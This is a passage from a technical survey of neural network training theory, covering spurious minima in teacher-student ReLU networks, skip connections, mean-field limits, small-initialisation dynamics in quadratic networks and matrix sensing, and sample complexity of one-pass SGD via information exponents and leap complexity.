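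But the theorem covers only minima that a wide student inherits from a narrow one. A wide student may also have new minima, as the runs with one surplus neuron show.

### A teacher with spurious minima at every width

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher for which extra neurons never remove all the spurious minima (*Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*). They found much of the proof with generative AI and checked it in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

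The teacher has two-dimensional inputs and three neurons of length one, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°, all with output weight one. Training also adjusts the student's output weights. A neuron's strength is its output weight times its length. At every student width K ≥ 3, the loss has a spurious minimum where all output weights are positive.

For K = 3, the student's neurons are at about 65°, 190° and 320°. None is within 40° of a teacher neuron, yet the average squared error is about 0.0085, less than 2% of the variance of the labels.

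The splitting test is easy to apply here. In two dimensions the kink is a line through the origin, and the sign of Q(u) is the sign of the sum of two errors, S − T at the two points where that line crosses the unit circle. The coordinates that Zimmermann and colleagues give for the minimum lead to these values:

| Student neuron | Strength | Errors at the two points | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
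| 65° | 0.60 | +0.05, +0.06 | still a minimum |
| 190° | 1.39 | −0.17, −0.15 | saddle |
| 320° | 1.00 | −0.06, −0.09 | saddle |

Splitting the neuron at 65° does not help reduce the loss because the student's output along that neuron's kink is already too high, and tilting the two parts would raise it further. The neuron can therefore be split into any number of parts and the result is still a minimum. To prove this, Zimmermann and colleagues take any nearby student and merge the parts back into one neuron at their average angle, weighted by strength. Merging never raises the loss, and the merged student has three neurons and is close to the original minimum, so neither it nor the nearby student has a lower loss than that minimum.

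The three strengths add up to 2.996, so this minimum satisfies the length condition of Safran and colleagues, although their theorem also requires perpendicular teacher neurons. Its conclusion still holds here, since two of the three neurons each turn the minimum into a saddle when split. But the theorem guarantees only one such neuron, and all of a wide student's extra neurons can come from splitting a different one.

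Zimmermann and colleagues also show that at any local minimum with non-negative output weights, in any input dimension, every student neuron that contributes to the output lies in the subspace spanned by the teacher's neurons. At a spurious minimum of this kind, these neurons are therefore in the right subspace but wrongly arranged within it. With two-dimensional inputs and positive output weights, the student's neurons can also point in at most twice as many directions as the teacher has neurons, so at any such trap for the three-neuron teacher, even a student with a thousand neurons uses at most six directions.

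### What a skip connection changes

A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. Here it is a linear term b · x, so the student computes b · x + Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ · x), and training adjusts b along with the other parameters. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that this removes the spurious minima with non-negative student output weights. Their proof covers teachers whose output weights are positive and whose neurons lie in one plane, in any input dimension, and students with at least as many neurons as the teacher.

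The reason lies in the identity

[z]₊ = |z|/2 + z/2.

Every ReLU network is a sum of absolute values plus a linear function. For Gaussian inputs the two kinds of error are uncorrelated, so the loss is the error of the absolute-value part plus

¼ |Σₖ aₖwₖ − Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ|².

Without a skip connection, the same neurons have to fit both the linear part and the absolute-value part. At the three-neuron minimum, the linear part accounts for only about 3% of the loss. Some small changes to the neurons would reduce the loss from the absolute-value part, but they would increase the loss from the linear part by at least as much. With a skip connection, b fits the linear part, so the neurons can make these changes without worsening that fit.

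The rest of the proof concerns the absolute-value part. Since |z| = |−z|, only the line along which a neuron points matters. At a spurious minimum, the student's lines and the teacher's lines would have to alternate around the circle, which requires equal numbers of each. There are therefore no spurious minima when K > M. For K = M, Zimmermann and colleagues rule them out by constructing a direction in which the loss falls.

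A student with a skip connection therefore recovers the teacher's neurons only up to sign. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the result holds without the restriction to a plane. The result describes the shape of the loss and does not show that gradient descent reaches a minimum or keeps the output weights non-negative during training.

### Infinitely many neurons

A spurious minimum matters only if training ends there. In 2018 Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved that training a student with infinitely many neurons does not end at a spurious minimum if the weights start from a suitable distribution and training converges.

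Their analysis uses the mean-field limit. With a factor of 1/K in front of the sum, the student's output is an average over its neurons, and as K grows the average becomes an integral:

S(x) = ∫ a σ(w · x) dν(a, w).

Here ν describes how the neurons are distributed over all possible weights. Gradient descent moves each neuron downhill on the potential

V(a, w) = 2a E[(S(x) − T(x)) σ(w · x)],

which depends on all the other neurons through S. The resulting movement of ν is a Wasserstein gradient flow, meaning steepest descent when the distance between two distributions is the cost of transporting one into the other.

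The output S is linear in ν and the squared loss is convex in S, so the loss is convex in ν. If the loss is above its minimum and ν has stopped changing, there must be a place where V is negative and adding neurons would lower the loss. Gradient descent can only move existing neurons, so it cannot create new ones there.

Chizat and Bach therefore require the starting neurons to cover every direction. Neurons move continuously, so they still cover every direction at any finite time. Some of them then lie where V is negative, and these keep growing because scaling up a neuron's weights scales up its effect, which contradicts the assumption that ν had settled.

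The theorem also requires the activation function to scale suitably, as the ReLU does when the output weights are trained too, and the loss to satisfy smoothness conditions that the ReLU's kink makes awkward. It assumes that the flow converges, and it doesn't give a convergence rate or a sufficient number of neurons. A student needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with d to have one within a fixed small angle of every direction.

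The three-neuron teacher shows why spurious minima at every finite width do not contradict this. At its spurious minimum, V is negative for a neuron at 240° with a positive output weight, so adding a small neuron there would lower the loss. But a student at this minimum has all its neurons at 65°, 190° and 320°, however many there are. A very wide random start also has neurons near 240°, and these would grow, so a sufficiently spread-out start does not lead to the minimum.

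A related result of Zimmermann and colleagues holds for finite students. With three or more input dimensions and no skip connection, any local minimum that includes a neuron with zero strength has zero loss. Turning such a neuron doesn't change the loss, and if any error remained, some small turn would let the neuron reduce it by growing.

Adding noise allows a stronger result. In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to every training step, which amounts to adding λ times the negative entropy of ν to the loss. This penalty favours spread-out distributions and makes the minimiser unique, and they prove that training converges to it. When the noise level λ is low, the neurons still cluster near the teacher's hidden directions. For multi-index targets whose link functions fit the model, the prediction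 error then shrinks like Md/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. These results describe the endpoint of training for an infinitely wide student, which may take a long time to reach at low noise.

### How often small students fail

Sandbrink and colleagues, who found teachers with well-separated neurons the easiest to match, used networks with biases and output weights of either sign, and trained the students on 10,000 Gaussian inputs. Their three kinds of teacher were:

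- Spread-out teachers have neurons whose directions are as far apart as possible, with half the output weights at +1 and half at −1.
- Standard teachers have Gaussian weights and no biases.
- Narrow-cone teachers have neurons within 22.5° of a common direction, with different biases and all output weights at +1.

The final losses fell into two widely separated groups, so the exact success threshold (10⁻¹⁸) matters little. The success rates below are for ReLU students with the same number of neurons as the teacher, and count only runs that finished.

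| Teacher neurons | Input dimension | Spread-out | Standard | Narrow cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 | 16 | 73% | 63% | 48% |

Success becomes rarer as the teacher gets wider. With 16 teacher neurons in two dimensions, about a fifth of the runs finished, and at most a tenth of those succeeded. Success rates rise with the number of input dimensions up to eight and drop at 16 dimensions, but a third of the 16-dimensional runs did not finish, so the drop is hard to interpret.

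Even with two teacher neurons, a third of the students of standard teachers failed. In the simpler setting of Safran and Shamir, gradient descent always succeeded for students with fewer than six neurons. Part of the difference comes from a kind of failure that cannot occur with the bias-free population loss. A bias shifts a neuron's kink away from the origin, and during training the kink can move past all the data. The neuron is then either off for every example and has no gradient, or on for every example and acts as a linear function. Sandbrink and colleagues call such a neuron "out of bounds". The other failures are interior minima, where all the kinks lie within the data but the neurons are badly arranged.

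The kind of teacher affects which failure is more common. More neurons go out of bounds with narrow-cone and standard teachers, while students of spread-out teachers more often stop at interior minima. For example, if a two-neuron teacher has output weights of opposite signs, a two-neuron student can reach an interior minimum where both its neurons align with the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched.

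The three kinds of teacher differ in their directions, signs and biases at once, so Sandbrink and colleagues also swapped the signs. Spread-out teachers with equal signs and narrow-cone teachers with mixed signs were both only slightly easier than the original narrow-cone teachers, so the advantage of the spread-out teachers seems to require both varied directions and mixed signs. Equal signs led mostly to out-of-bounds neurons, and mixed signs led mostly to interior minima.

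Changing the learning rates of individual layers prevented many of these failures. Success rates rose for all three kinds of teacher when the output weights learned faster or the first-layer biases learned slower, and fell when the biases learned faster. The likely reason is that a neuron whose output weight starts with the wrong sign fits better if its kink moves out of the data, and a fast output weight can change sign before a slow bias has moved the kink that far. In tests with one teacher neuron and one student neuron, students that started with the wrong sign never succeeded. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, did not raise the success rate.

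Extra neurons also help, but not with every teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which students rarely matched the hardest teachers, even with twice as many neurons.

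## Small initialisation and the solvable case of quadratic networks

Gradient descent on the population loss does not get stuck in this way when the activation function is the square, σ(z) = z², and the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher. Its path also has a nearly explicit formula. Quadratic networks are therefore the best-understood case in which the student's neurons move far during training, and they show most clearly why theorists start training from very small weights.

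### A quadratic network is a matrix

With all output weights fixed at one, the student computes

S(x) = Σₖ (wₖ · x)² = xᵀZx, where Z = Σₖ wₖwₖᵀ.

Here wₖwₖᵀ is the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of wₖ. Each such matrix has rank one, so Z has rank at most K. The teacher likewise corresponds to the matrix Z* = Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ, which has rank M if the teacher's weight vectors are linearly independent. Learning the teacher's function therefore means recovering Z*, which is low-rank when M is much smaller than d.

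The population loss depends only on the matrix error Δ = Z − Z*. Let δ₁, …, δ_d be the eigenvalues of Δ. In the coordinates given by its eigenvectors, S(x) − T(x) is Σᵢ δᵢzᵢ², where the zᵢ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The average of zᵢ⁴ is 3 and the average of zᵢ²zⱼ² is 1, so

L = 3 Σᵢ δᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ δᵢδⱼ = 2‖Δ‖² + (tr Δ)²,

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ and tr Δ is the sum of its diagonal entries.

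This loss is convex in Z but not in the weights, which are what training changes. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, nevertheless proved that all its local minima are global. Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) ends at Z = Z* from almost any random start whenever K ≥ M. A narrower student keeps only the K largest eigenvalues of Z* and overestimates them. For example, if the teacher's eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, a one-neuron student learns the first direction with eigenvalue 1.17. With unlimited data, then, the size of the initial weights does not affect what the student finally learns.

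### Large eigenvalues first

Let W be the matrix whose columns are the student's weight vectors, so that Z = WWᵀ. Gradient flow on L/4 is

dW/dt = −2ΔW − tr(Δ)W.

Without the trace term this is the Oja flow, which has an exact solution. Take a diagonal Z* with entries μᵢ, and a student with d neurons, one along each axis, so that Z starts as z₀ times the identity matrix. Z then stays diagonal, and its entries follow separate equations:

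dzᵢ/dt = 4zᵢ(μᵢ − zᵢ), so zᵢ(t) = μᵢ / [1 + (μᵢ/z₀ − 1) exp(−4μᵢt)].

Each entry grows like exp(4μᵢt) while it is small, then levels off at μᵢ. It reaches half its final value at time ln(μᵢ/z₀ − 1)/(4μᵢ). Starting from z₀ = 0.001, this takes 1.73 units of time for an eigenvalue of 1 and 3.11 for an eigenvalue of 0.5. When the entry for the larger eigenvalue is half learned, the other has reached only 6% of its final value, or 0.2% if z₀ = 10⁻⁶. With a small initialisation, the student therefore learns the teacher one eigenvalue at a time, and Z is close to a low-rank matrix at every stage.

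Where μᵢ is zero, the solution is z₀/(1 + 4z₀t). These entries shrink very slowly, taking 250 units of time to halve from 0.001.

The trace term adds the same amount, −2 tr(Δ), to the growth rate of every entry. It doesn't change the ratios between entries, but early in training it makes all of them grow, including those whose target is zero. A quadratic network therefore first learns roughly the right average output, with most of Z in directions unrelated to the teacher.

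### Few examples and power iteration

A symmetric d × d matrix has about d²/2 free entries, so with fewer examples than that, a wide student can often fit the data with a wrong Z. Theorists study a more general problem, matrix sensing, in which each label is yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, Z*⟩, where Aᵢ is a known matrix and the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. In a quadratic network, Aᵢ = xᵢxᵢᵀ.

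A gradient step of size η on the training loss replaces W by

W + η [(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨Aᵢ, WWᵀ⟩) Aᵢ] W.

Suppose W starts as a random matrix multiplied by a tiny number α. WWᵀ is of order α² and hardly affects the bracket, so each early step multiplies W by nearly the same matrix, I + ηY, with Y = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢAᵢ. Repeated multiplication by a fixed matrix is power iteration, a standard method for finding leading eigenvectors. If the entries of Aᵢ are independent standard Gaussians, the average of Y is Z*, so the columns of W turn towards the teacher's subspace before the loss falls noticeably.

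Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, proved that this picture holds for students of any width K ≥ M. Their proof divides training into an alignment phase, a growth phase in which the aligned part of W reaches its full size, and a final phase in which WWᵀ converges to Z* up to a small error. The error shrinks as a power of α, while the training time grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so a smaller α improves accuracy with little extra training.

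The theorem assumes that the measurements have the restricted isometry property. For every matrix Q up to a certain rank,

(1 − δ)‖Q‖² ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, Q⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖Q‖².

The training loss is then close to the true error when the error matrix has low rank, but can be far from it when the rank is high. Gaussian measurements have the property for rank r when n is at least about dr/δ². The theorem requires δ to shrink like 1/√M, so the number of measurements needed is about dM² times a power of the ratio between the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of Z*, and does not depend on the student's width.

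Li, Ma and Zhang (2019), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, had already proved recovery for a student with d neurons, which has d² weights. In their argument, so many weights do not prevent recovery because gradient descent on the population loss, started from a small initialisation, passes through matrices of nearly low rank. The restricted isometry property makes the training gradient close to the population gradient on such matrices, so training on few examples follows almost the same path. Each step adds small errors in other directions, but W reaches the teacher before they build up. In their bound, the final error depends on the size of the initialisation and not on the number of weights, and the bound holds for so many steps that early stopping is unnecessary.

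For d = 10,000 and a teacher with two perpendicular neurons, the condition of Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, ignoring constants, allows an initialisation scale α of about 10⁻⁴ for a student with 10,000 neurons, but only about 10⁻¹⁵ for a student with four. Four random vectors span a subspace that is almost perpendicular to the teacher's, so the narrow student needs more steps of power iteration before WWᵀ stops being negligible. In the bound on training time, the alignment phase contributes 4.6 for the four-neuron student and 0.7 for the wide one. The growth phase contributes ln(1/α), which is about 35 when α is 10⁻¹⁵, so at equal α the bound is only modestly smaller for the wide student.

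### What goes wrong from a large start

Li and colleagues tested how the initialisation scale α affects recovery, using a rank-5 target and 25d Gaussian measurements. With α = 1, the training error fell below 10⁻⁴, but the relative error in Z stayed at around 0.1. The gap between training and test error narrowed as α decreased. With a large initialisation, Z starts with large components in many directions that the data barely constrain, and fitting the data does not require removing them. An initialisation large enough to make training lazy is worse still, because Z then stays too close to its initial value to recover Z*.

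The form WWᵀ also matters. Li and colleagues ran gradient descent on Z itself, resetting any negative eigenvalues to zero after each step. For a rank-one target and between 5d and 35d measurements, this did much worse than training W, and its results got worse as d rose from 100 to 150. A step on Z adds sampling noise to every direction at once, whereas a step on W multiplies the current W, so directions that start small stay small for a long time.

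These experiments used Gaussian Aᵢ, but the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ of an actual quadratic network do not have the restricted isometry property. If Q = uuᵀ, where u is the unit vector along the first input x₁, the first example alone contributes |x₁|⁴/n, or about d²/n, to an average that should be close to one. This contribution is about 1,000 when d = 10,000 and n = 10d.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm. At each step it discards examples on which the student's output is very large and rescales W to cancel the trace term. It also requires the value of tr Z*, which one can estimate from the average label. They proved that this version works with about dM⁵ examples, up to logarithmic factors and the eigenvalue ratio, but left open the case of ordinary gradient descent.

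Small initialisation may also matter less for quadratic networks than for general matrix sensing. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi point out that when the Aᵢ have no negative eigenvalues, as with xᵢxᵢᵀ, the data alone can sometimes determine Z*. The labels nearly fix the trace of Z, and WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues to offset unwanted positive ones. Martin and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Stefano Sarao Mannelli, Eric Vanden-Eijnden and Lenka Zdeborová that more than 2d examples are enough for gradient flow when the teacher has one neuron and the student has at least d.

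### Surplus width slows the end of training

The main drawback of surplus neurons is that the entries with μᵢ = 0 decay slowly. Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, proved that when K > M, the squared error after t steps of gradient descent on ‖Δ‖² eventually stays above a constant times 1/t². The error falls exponentially when K = M.

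To see where the difference comes from, split W into a part A inside the teacher's subspace and a part B outside it. Under the Oja flow,

dB/dt = −2B(AᵀA + BᵀB).

The K × K matrix AᵀA has rank at most M. If K = M, it becomes invertible as the student learns and shrinks B exponentially fast. If K > M, AᵀA has no effect on K − M combinations of neurons. For those, only BᵀB shrinks B, and its effect weakens as B gets smaller.

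Bocchi and colleagues found the same directions when they examined the curvature of the loss at its minima. There are (d − M)(K − M) of them, in addition to the flat directions that come from rotating the neurons, and they exist only for a wide student (K > M).

The slow phase may matter little in practice. In the diagonal example, the leftover entries start at 0.001 and only decrease, so the slow phase affects the last digits of the answer but not whether the student recovers the teacher.

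Xiong and colleagues also restored exponential convergence by replacing WWᵀ with a product FGᵀ of two separately trained matrices. For a single surplus entry fg with target zero, gradient flow gives df/dt = −fg² and dg/dt = −gf², which keeps f² − g² constant. If f starts larger than g, it can never shrink to zero, so g keeps decaying exponentially. However, the rate is proportional to α², which is about a millionth if the factors start near 0.001. Xiong and colleagues removed this dependence by unbalancing the two factors in one step late in training.

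### Student width in the 2026 analyses

Bocchi and colleagues studied one-pass SGD with fixed K and M as d grows, for a teacher with perpendicular neurons. The lengths of the student's weight vectors settle first, with no alignment, as the trace term suggests. The loss then stays on a plateau while the overlaps with the teacher grow exponentially. During this time the average relative fall in the loss is

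4ε² [exp(16t/M) − 1] / [1 + 2/M − K/(K + 2)],

where t is the number of examples divided by d and multiplied by the learning rate, and ε is the typical overlap at the start, about 1/√d. This assumes a small learning rate that increases in proportion to K, which their numerical tests favoured.

The student's width appears only in the denominator. With M = 3 and d = 10,000, the formula implies that a very wide student reduces its loss by 10% only about 8% sooner than a three-neuron student. Extra neurons help so little because the share of Z along any one teacher direction starts at about 1/d whatever the width.

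Width has a larger effect when data are limited and the teacher is wide too. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, let K and M grow in proportion to d, and n in proportion to d². The theorems for small starts say nothing useful here, because dM² is then of order d³. Martin and colleagues calculated how many noiseless examples gradient flow needs to recover Z* exactly, both without a penalty on the weights and with a very weak penalty on their squared size. That penalty equals a penalty on tr Z, which favours matrices of low rank. Their formulas give these values of n/d²:

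| Teacher neurons | Student of the same width | Student with d neurons, weak penalty | Student with d neurons, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1d | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.298 |
| 0.5d | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.438 |

For a student of the same width as the teacher, the values equal the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank M, divided by d². For the narrower teacher, surplus neurons triple the number of examples needed without the penalty and raise it by two thirds with the penalty. This number stops rising once the student's width reaches 0.55d without the penalty, or 0.30d with it.

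These results are less secure than the theorems above. The derivation uses methods from statistical physics, and some of its steps are not rigorous. It also replaces the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ with Gaussian ones. The values for wide students without a penalty come from a conjecture based on simulations. In those simulations the initial weights were not especially small, and their variance strongly affected the final error when there were too few examples for recovery.

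Martin and colleagues also qualify the finding that extra width slows training. With a fixed penalty and very large d, the squared distance from the final matrix falls as 1/t³ if the student has more neurons than the rank of the penalised solution, but only as 1/t if it has fewer.

### A ReLU network that learns a linear function

Small starts have also led to a complete proof for one ReLU problem in which both layers train. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, take the linear target y = v · x and the two-neuron student

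S(x) = a₁[w₁ · x]₊ − a₂[w₂ · x]₊,

with a₁ and a₂ positive at the start. Since v · x = [v · x]₊ − [−v · x]₊, the student fits perfectly when a₁w₁ = v and a₂w₂ = −v.

The loss also has infinitely many bad stationary points. For any c > 0, setting a₁w₁ = (c + 1)v and a₂w₂ = cv makes both neurons respond to the same half of the inputs. Together they compute [v · x]₊, so the student's output is correct on that half and zero on the other. These points are saddles, but no direction has negative curvature, so the usual arguments that gradient descent escapes saddles do not apply.

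A small start avoids them. While the student's output is negligible, gradient flow on half the squared loss gives

dw₁/dt = a₁v/2 and da₁/dt = (w₁ · v)/2,

and the same equations with v replaced by −v for the second neuron. Each neuron's output weight and its component along its own target direction therefore reinforce each other and grow exponentially, while the rest of its weight vector stays put. The output weights start at about σ, the scale of the initial weights, and the components along v at only about σ/√d, so the output weights decide which way each neuron turns.

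Tinaz and colleagues proved that gradient descent then converges exponentially fast to the correct neurons. It needs only a constant times d examples, which it can reuse at every step. The initialisation has to be only moderately small: in any dimension, it is enough for it to be below a constant times the square root of the length of v.

The theorem assumes that the two output weights begin with opposite signs. Random signs agree half the time, and in Tinaz and colleagues' experiments the student got stuck only in runs where they agreed. Wider students rarely have this problem, because all their output weights would have to share a sign.

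### The matrix but not the neurons

However, students with more than two neurons did not recover the individual neurons of the linear target in the experiments, since no single neuron lined up with v or −v. Only the weighted sum of the neurons with positive output weights matched v, and only the weighted sum of those with negative output weights matched −v. This is possible because [w · x]₊ − [−w · x]₊ equals w · x for any w, so different combinations of opposite neurons can add up to the same linear function. The kinks of ReLU neurons can cancel here because the output weights have both signs, which rules out the earlier case where every output weight was one.

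The neurons of a quadratic network are ambiguous even at K = M, as the earlier example of the turned pair showed. The student learns the eigenvectors of Z* in sequence, and these need not be teacher neurons. Suppose the teacher has two neurons of length one at an angle of 60 degrees. Z* then has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, with eigenvectors along v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂. From a small initialisation, the student first learns the direction halfway between the two neurons and later the direction of their difference, without ever separating v₁ from v₂.

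The random initialisation determines where the student's neurons end up. Bocchi and colleagues show that for a three-neuron teacher and a six-neuron student, the zero-loss solutions form a 12-dimensional surface. With a small learning rate, one-pass SGD ends at the point on this surface closest to the initial weights.

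## One pass over the data: how long a random start takes to find the hidden direction

For a quadratic target, the overlap with the teacher grows exponentially from about 1/√d, so a random start causes only a moderate delay. With other link functions, the delay can use up almost all of the training data. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) calculated the delay under one-pass SGD and found that it depends mainly on the link function's information exponent k, the lowest degree above zero in its Hermite expansion.

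### How the overlap grows

Take a single-index target y = g(v · x) and a student with one neuron, g(w · x), where w and v have length one. Each training step uses a new example and has two parts:

w̃ = w − (η/d) ∇ℓ, then w = w̃ / |w̃|.

Here ℓ = (g(w · x) − y)² is the loss on that example, and ∇ℓ is the part of its gradient perpendicular to w. The gradient is a multiple of x, whose length is about √d, so one step moves w by about η/√d. The second part of the update returns w to length one, so we only need to track the overlap m = w · v.

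The population loss is again a power series in m, 2 Σⱼ sⱼ(1 − mʲ), where sⱼ is the contribution of degree j to the average of g². When m is small, the lowest degree dominates the slope, which is about −2k sₖ mᵏ⁻¹. One step therefore raises the overlap, on average, by about

(η/d) C mᵏ⁻¹, where C = 2k sₖ.

If k = 1, this pull does not depend on m, and the overlap reaches a fixed value after about d/η steps. If k = 2, the pull is proportional to m, so the overlap grows exponentially and needs about (d/η) ln d steps. For larger k, the pull is much smaller than m, and solving the equation gives about d^(k/2)/η steps. The overlap grows very little during most of these steps. With k = 3, for example, an overlap that starts at 0.01 takes half of the steps to reach 0.02.

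### Why noise forces small steps

For d = 10,000 and k = 3, the last formula gives a million steps at η = 1. But the formula assumes that each step uses the population gradient, and the gradient from a single example contains far more noise than signal. Ignoring constants, the single-example gradient has an error of order one along v, while the signal at a random start is m² = 0.0001.

The errors have mean zero, so after T steps they add up to about η√T/d. This sum must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d, so η²T can be at most about d. Rescaling w leads to the same condition, because each step adds a random piece of length η/√d to w, and shrinking w back to length one reduces m by a fraction of about η²/d.

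For k ≥ 3, substituting T ≈ d^(k/2)/η into η²T ≤ d limits the step size η to at most about d^(−(k−2)/2). At the largest allowed step size, T is about d^(k−1).

A shorter argument gives the same count. The average of n gradients has an error of about 1/√n along v, which must be smaller than the initial slope, d^(−(k−1)/2), so n must exceed dᵏ⁻¹. Bruna and Hsu also describe a cruder argument, in which the slope must exceed the error over all d directions together, √(d/n), so n must exceed dᵏ.

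Ben Arous and colleagues made this reasoning rigorous. With a suitable step size, the overlap tends to one if the number of samples is well above d for k = 1, d(log d)² for k = 2 and dᵏ⁻¹(log d)² for k ≥ 3. It stays near zero if the number is well below d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and dᵏ⁻¹ for k ≥ 3. For k ≥ 3, the negative result assumes step sizes about as small as the noise requires. For arbitrary constant step sizes, they could rule out success only up to about d^(k/2) samples.

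The table gives orders of magnitude for d = 10,000, ignoring constants, and ignoring logarithms except in the sample count for k = 2. The last column is dᵏ, which *Escaping mediocrity* (Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) gives as the number of samples a random-features student needs to learn a degree-k component.

| k | Example link | Pull at m = 0.01 | Largest step size η | Samples, one-pass SGD | Samples, random features |
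|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | 1 | 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 2 | z² | 0.01 | 1 | 9 × 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| 4 | z² exp(−z²) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |

For k ≥ 3, moving the neuron reduces the number of samples needed by only one factor of d if the link function has a single degree, but by much more if it also has lower-degree parts. With z³, for example, the linear part moves the neuron to v within about 10⁴ samples. Once the neuron points along v, it also fits the cubic part, which would take 10¹² samples with random features.

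Large information exponents are unusual. The ReLU and the sigmoid have k = 1, and z² and |z| have k = 2. The last link in the table has k = 4 only because its average product with He₂ is exactly zero.

### Search and descent

Once the overlap is well away from zero, the information exponent hardly affects how many more samples the student needs. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that a student with any fixed positive overlap reaches an overlap close to one within order d further samples. For d = 10,000 and k = 3, this final descent uses only about one in 10,000 of the total samples, with the rest spent searching for the direction.

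They also ran simulations in 3,000 dimensions. With 1.5 million examples available, students that started at an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly for both z² and z³ − 3z. From random starts, the runs used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, almost all of them in the search for the hidden direction. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, show that many non-Gaussian inputs produce the same descent as Gaussian inputs, but not necessarily the same fluctuations near a stationary point.

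Half of all random starts have a negative overlap m. This doesn't matter if the link function is even, because −v then gives the same labels as v. But if k is odd and at least 3, the pull moves m from, say, −0.01 up towards zero and vanishes as m gets there. The theorems therefore assume that the initial overlap is positive. A student with many neurons will have some that meet this condition.

The calculation also assumes that the student's activation function equals the link function. If they differ, the product of their degree-j coefficients takes the place of sⱼ in the slope, and this product can be negative or zero. Ben Arous and colleagues give several examples for a student with one neuron:

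- If the lowest product is negative, the pull points away from v, and the student does not find v in any polynomial number of steps.
- If the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, the overlap stops at about 0.71, which is weak recovery only.
- If the student is linear and the target is He₂, the population loss is completely flat.

Surplus neurons with output weights of both signs protect against the first problem, but extra width does little to shorten the search, which takes on the order of d log d samples at every width. Arnaboldi and colleagues derived a formula for the number of samples needed to reduce the loss on a quadratic target by a given fraction. With d = 10,000, noiseless labels and the best learning rate, a 10% reduction takes about 207,000 samples for one neuron and 31,000 for an infinitely wide student. Most of this gain comes from each neuron taking steps six times as large,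 which is possible because averaging over many neurons makes the student's output less noisy.

### Several directions: staircases and leaps

With several hidden directions, a direction that the student has already found can help it find the next one. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets on inputs whose d coordinates are all +1 or −1:

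h₁ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and h₂ = z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Both targets depend on the same four coordinates, which the student must identify from the data. Suppose a neuron's weights all start at about 1/√d in size. For the target h₂, the expected gradient on the weight of z₁ is proportional to the product of the weights of z₂, z₃ and z₄. That product is about d^(−3/2), or 10⁻⁶ for d = 10,000. The gradients on the other three weights are equally small, so all four weights have to grow together, which takes about d³ steps.

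The term z₁ in the target h₁ gives the first weight a gradient of order one. Once that weight is large, the term z₁z₂ gives the second weight a gradient of about the same size, and the third and fourth weights grow in the same way. Each stage takes order d steps, so learning h₁ takes about 10⁴ steps instead of 10¹².

The leap complexity extends this idea to other targets. Its definition expands the target as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials (or products of coordinates, for inputs of ±1) and puts the terms in some order. The leap of a term is its total degree in the coordinates that no earlier term contains. The leap complexity is the largest leap, minimised over all orderings, so it is 1 for h₁ and 4 for h₂. For a single-index target it equals the information exponent. Unlike the information exponent, which describes only the start of training, the leap complexity covers the whole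 path.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithms, are necessary and sufficient for one-pass SGD on an ordinary fully connected network. For inputs of ±1, the conjecture allows exceptions for special values of the coefficients. Adding the intermediate term z₁z₂ to the target z₁z₂z₃z₄ lowers the leap to 2, which reduces the conjectured number of steps from order d³ to order d, up to logarithms. Kernel methods gain nothing from the extra terms and need at least order d⁴ samples for all three targets.

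In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a 300-neuron network on

z₁ + z₁⋯z₅ + z₁⋯z₉ + z₁⋯z₁₄

in 100 dimensions. The test error fell in stages, with long plateaus between them. The network picked up the four terms in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, which fits leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

Their proof covers only the case where the inputs are Gaussian, the hidden directions lie along coordinate axes, and each term contains the previous one and has a leap of at least two. The algorithm trains the first layer before the second and caps weights that grow too large. For leap one, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for learning in a number of steps of order d.

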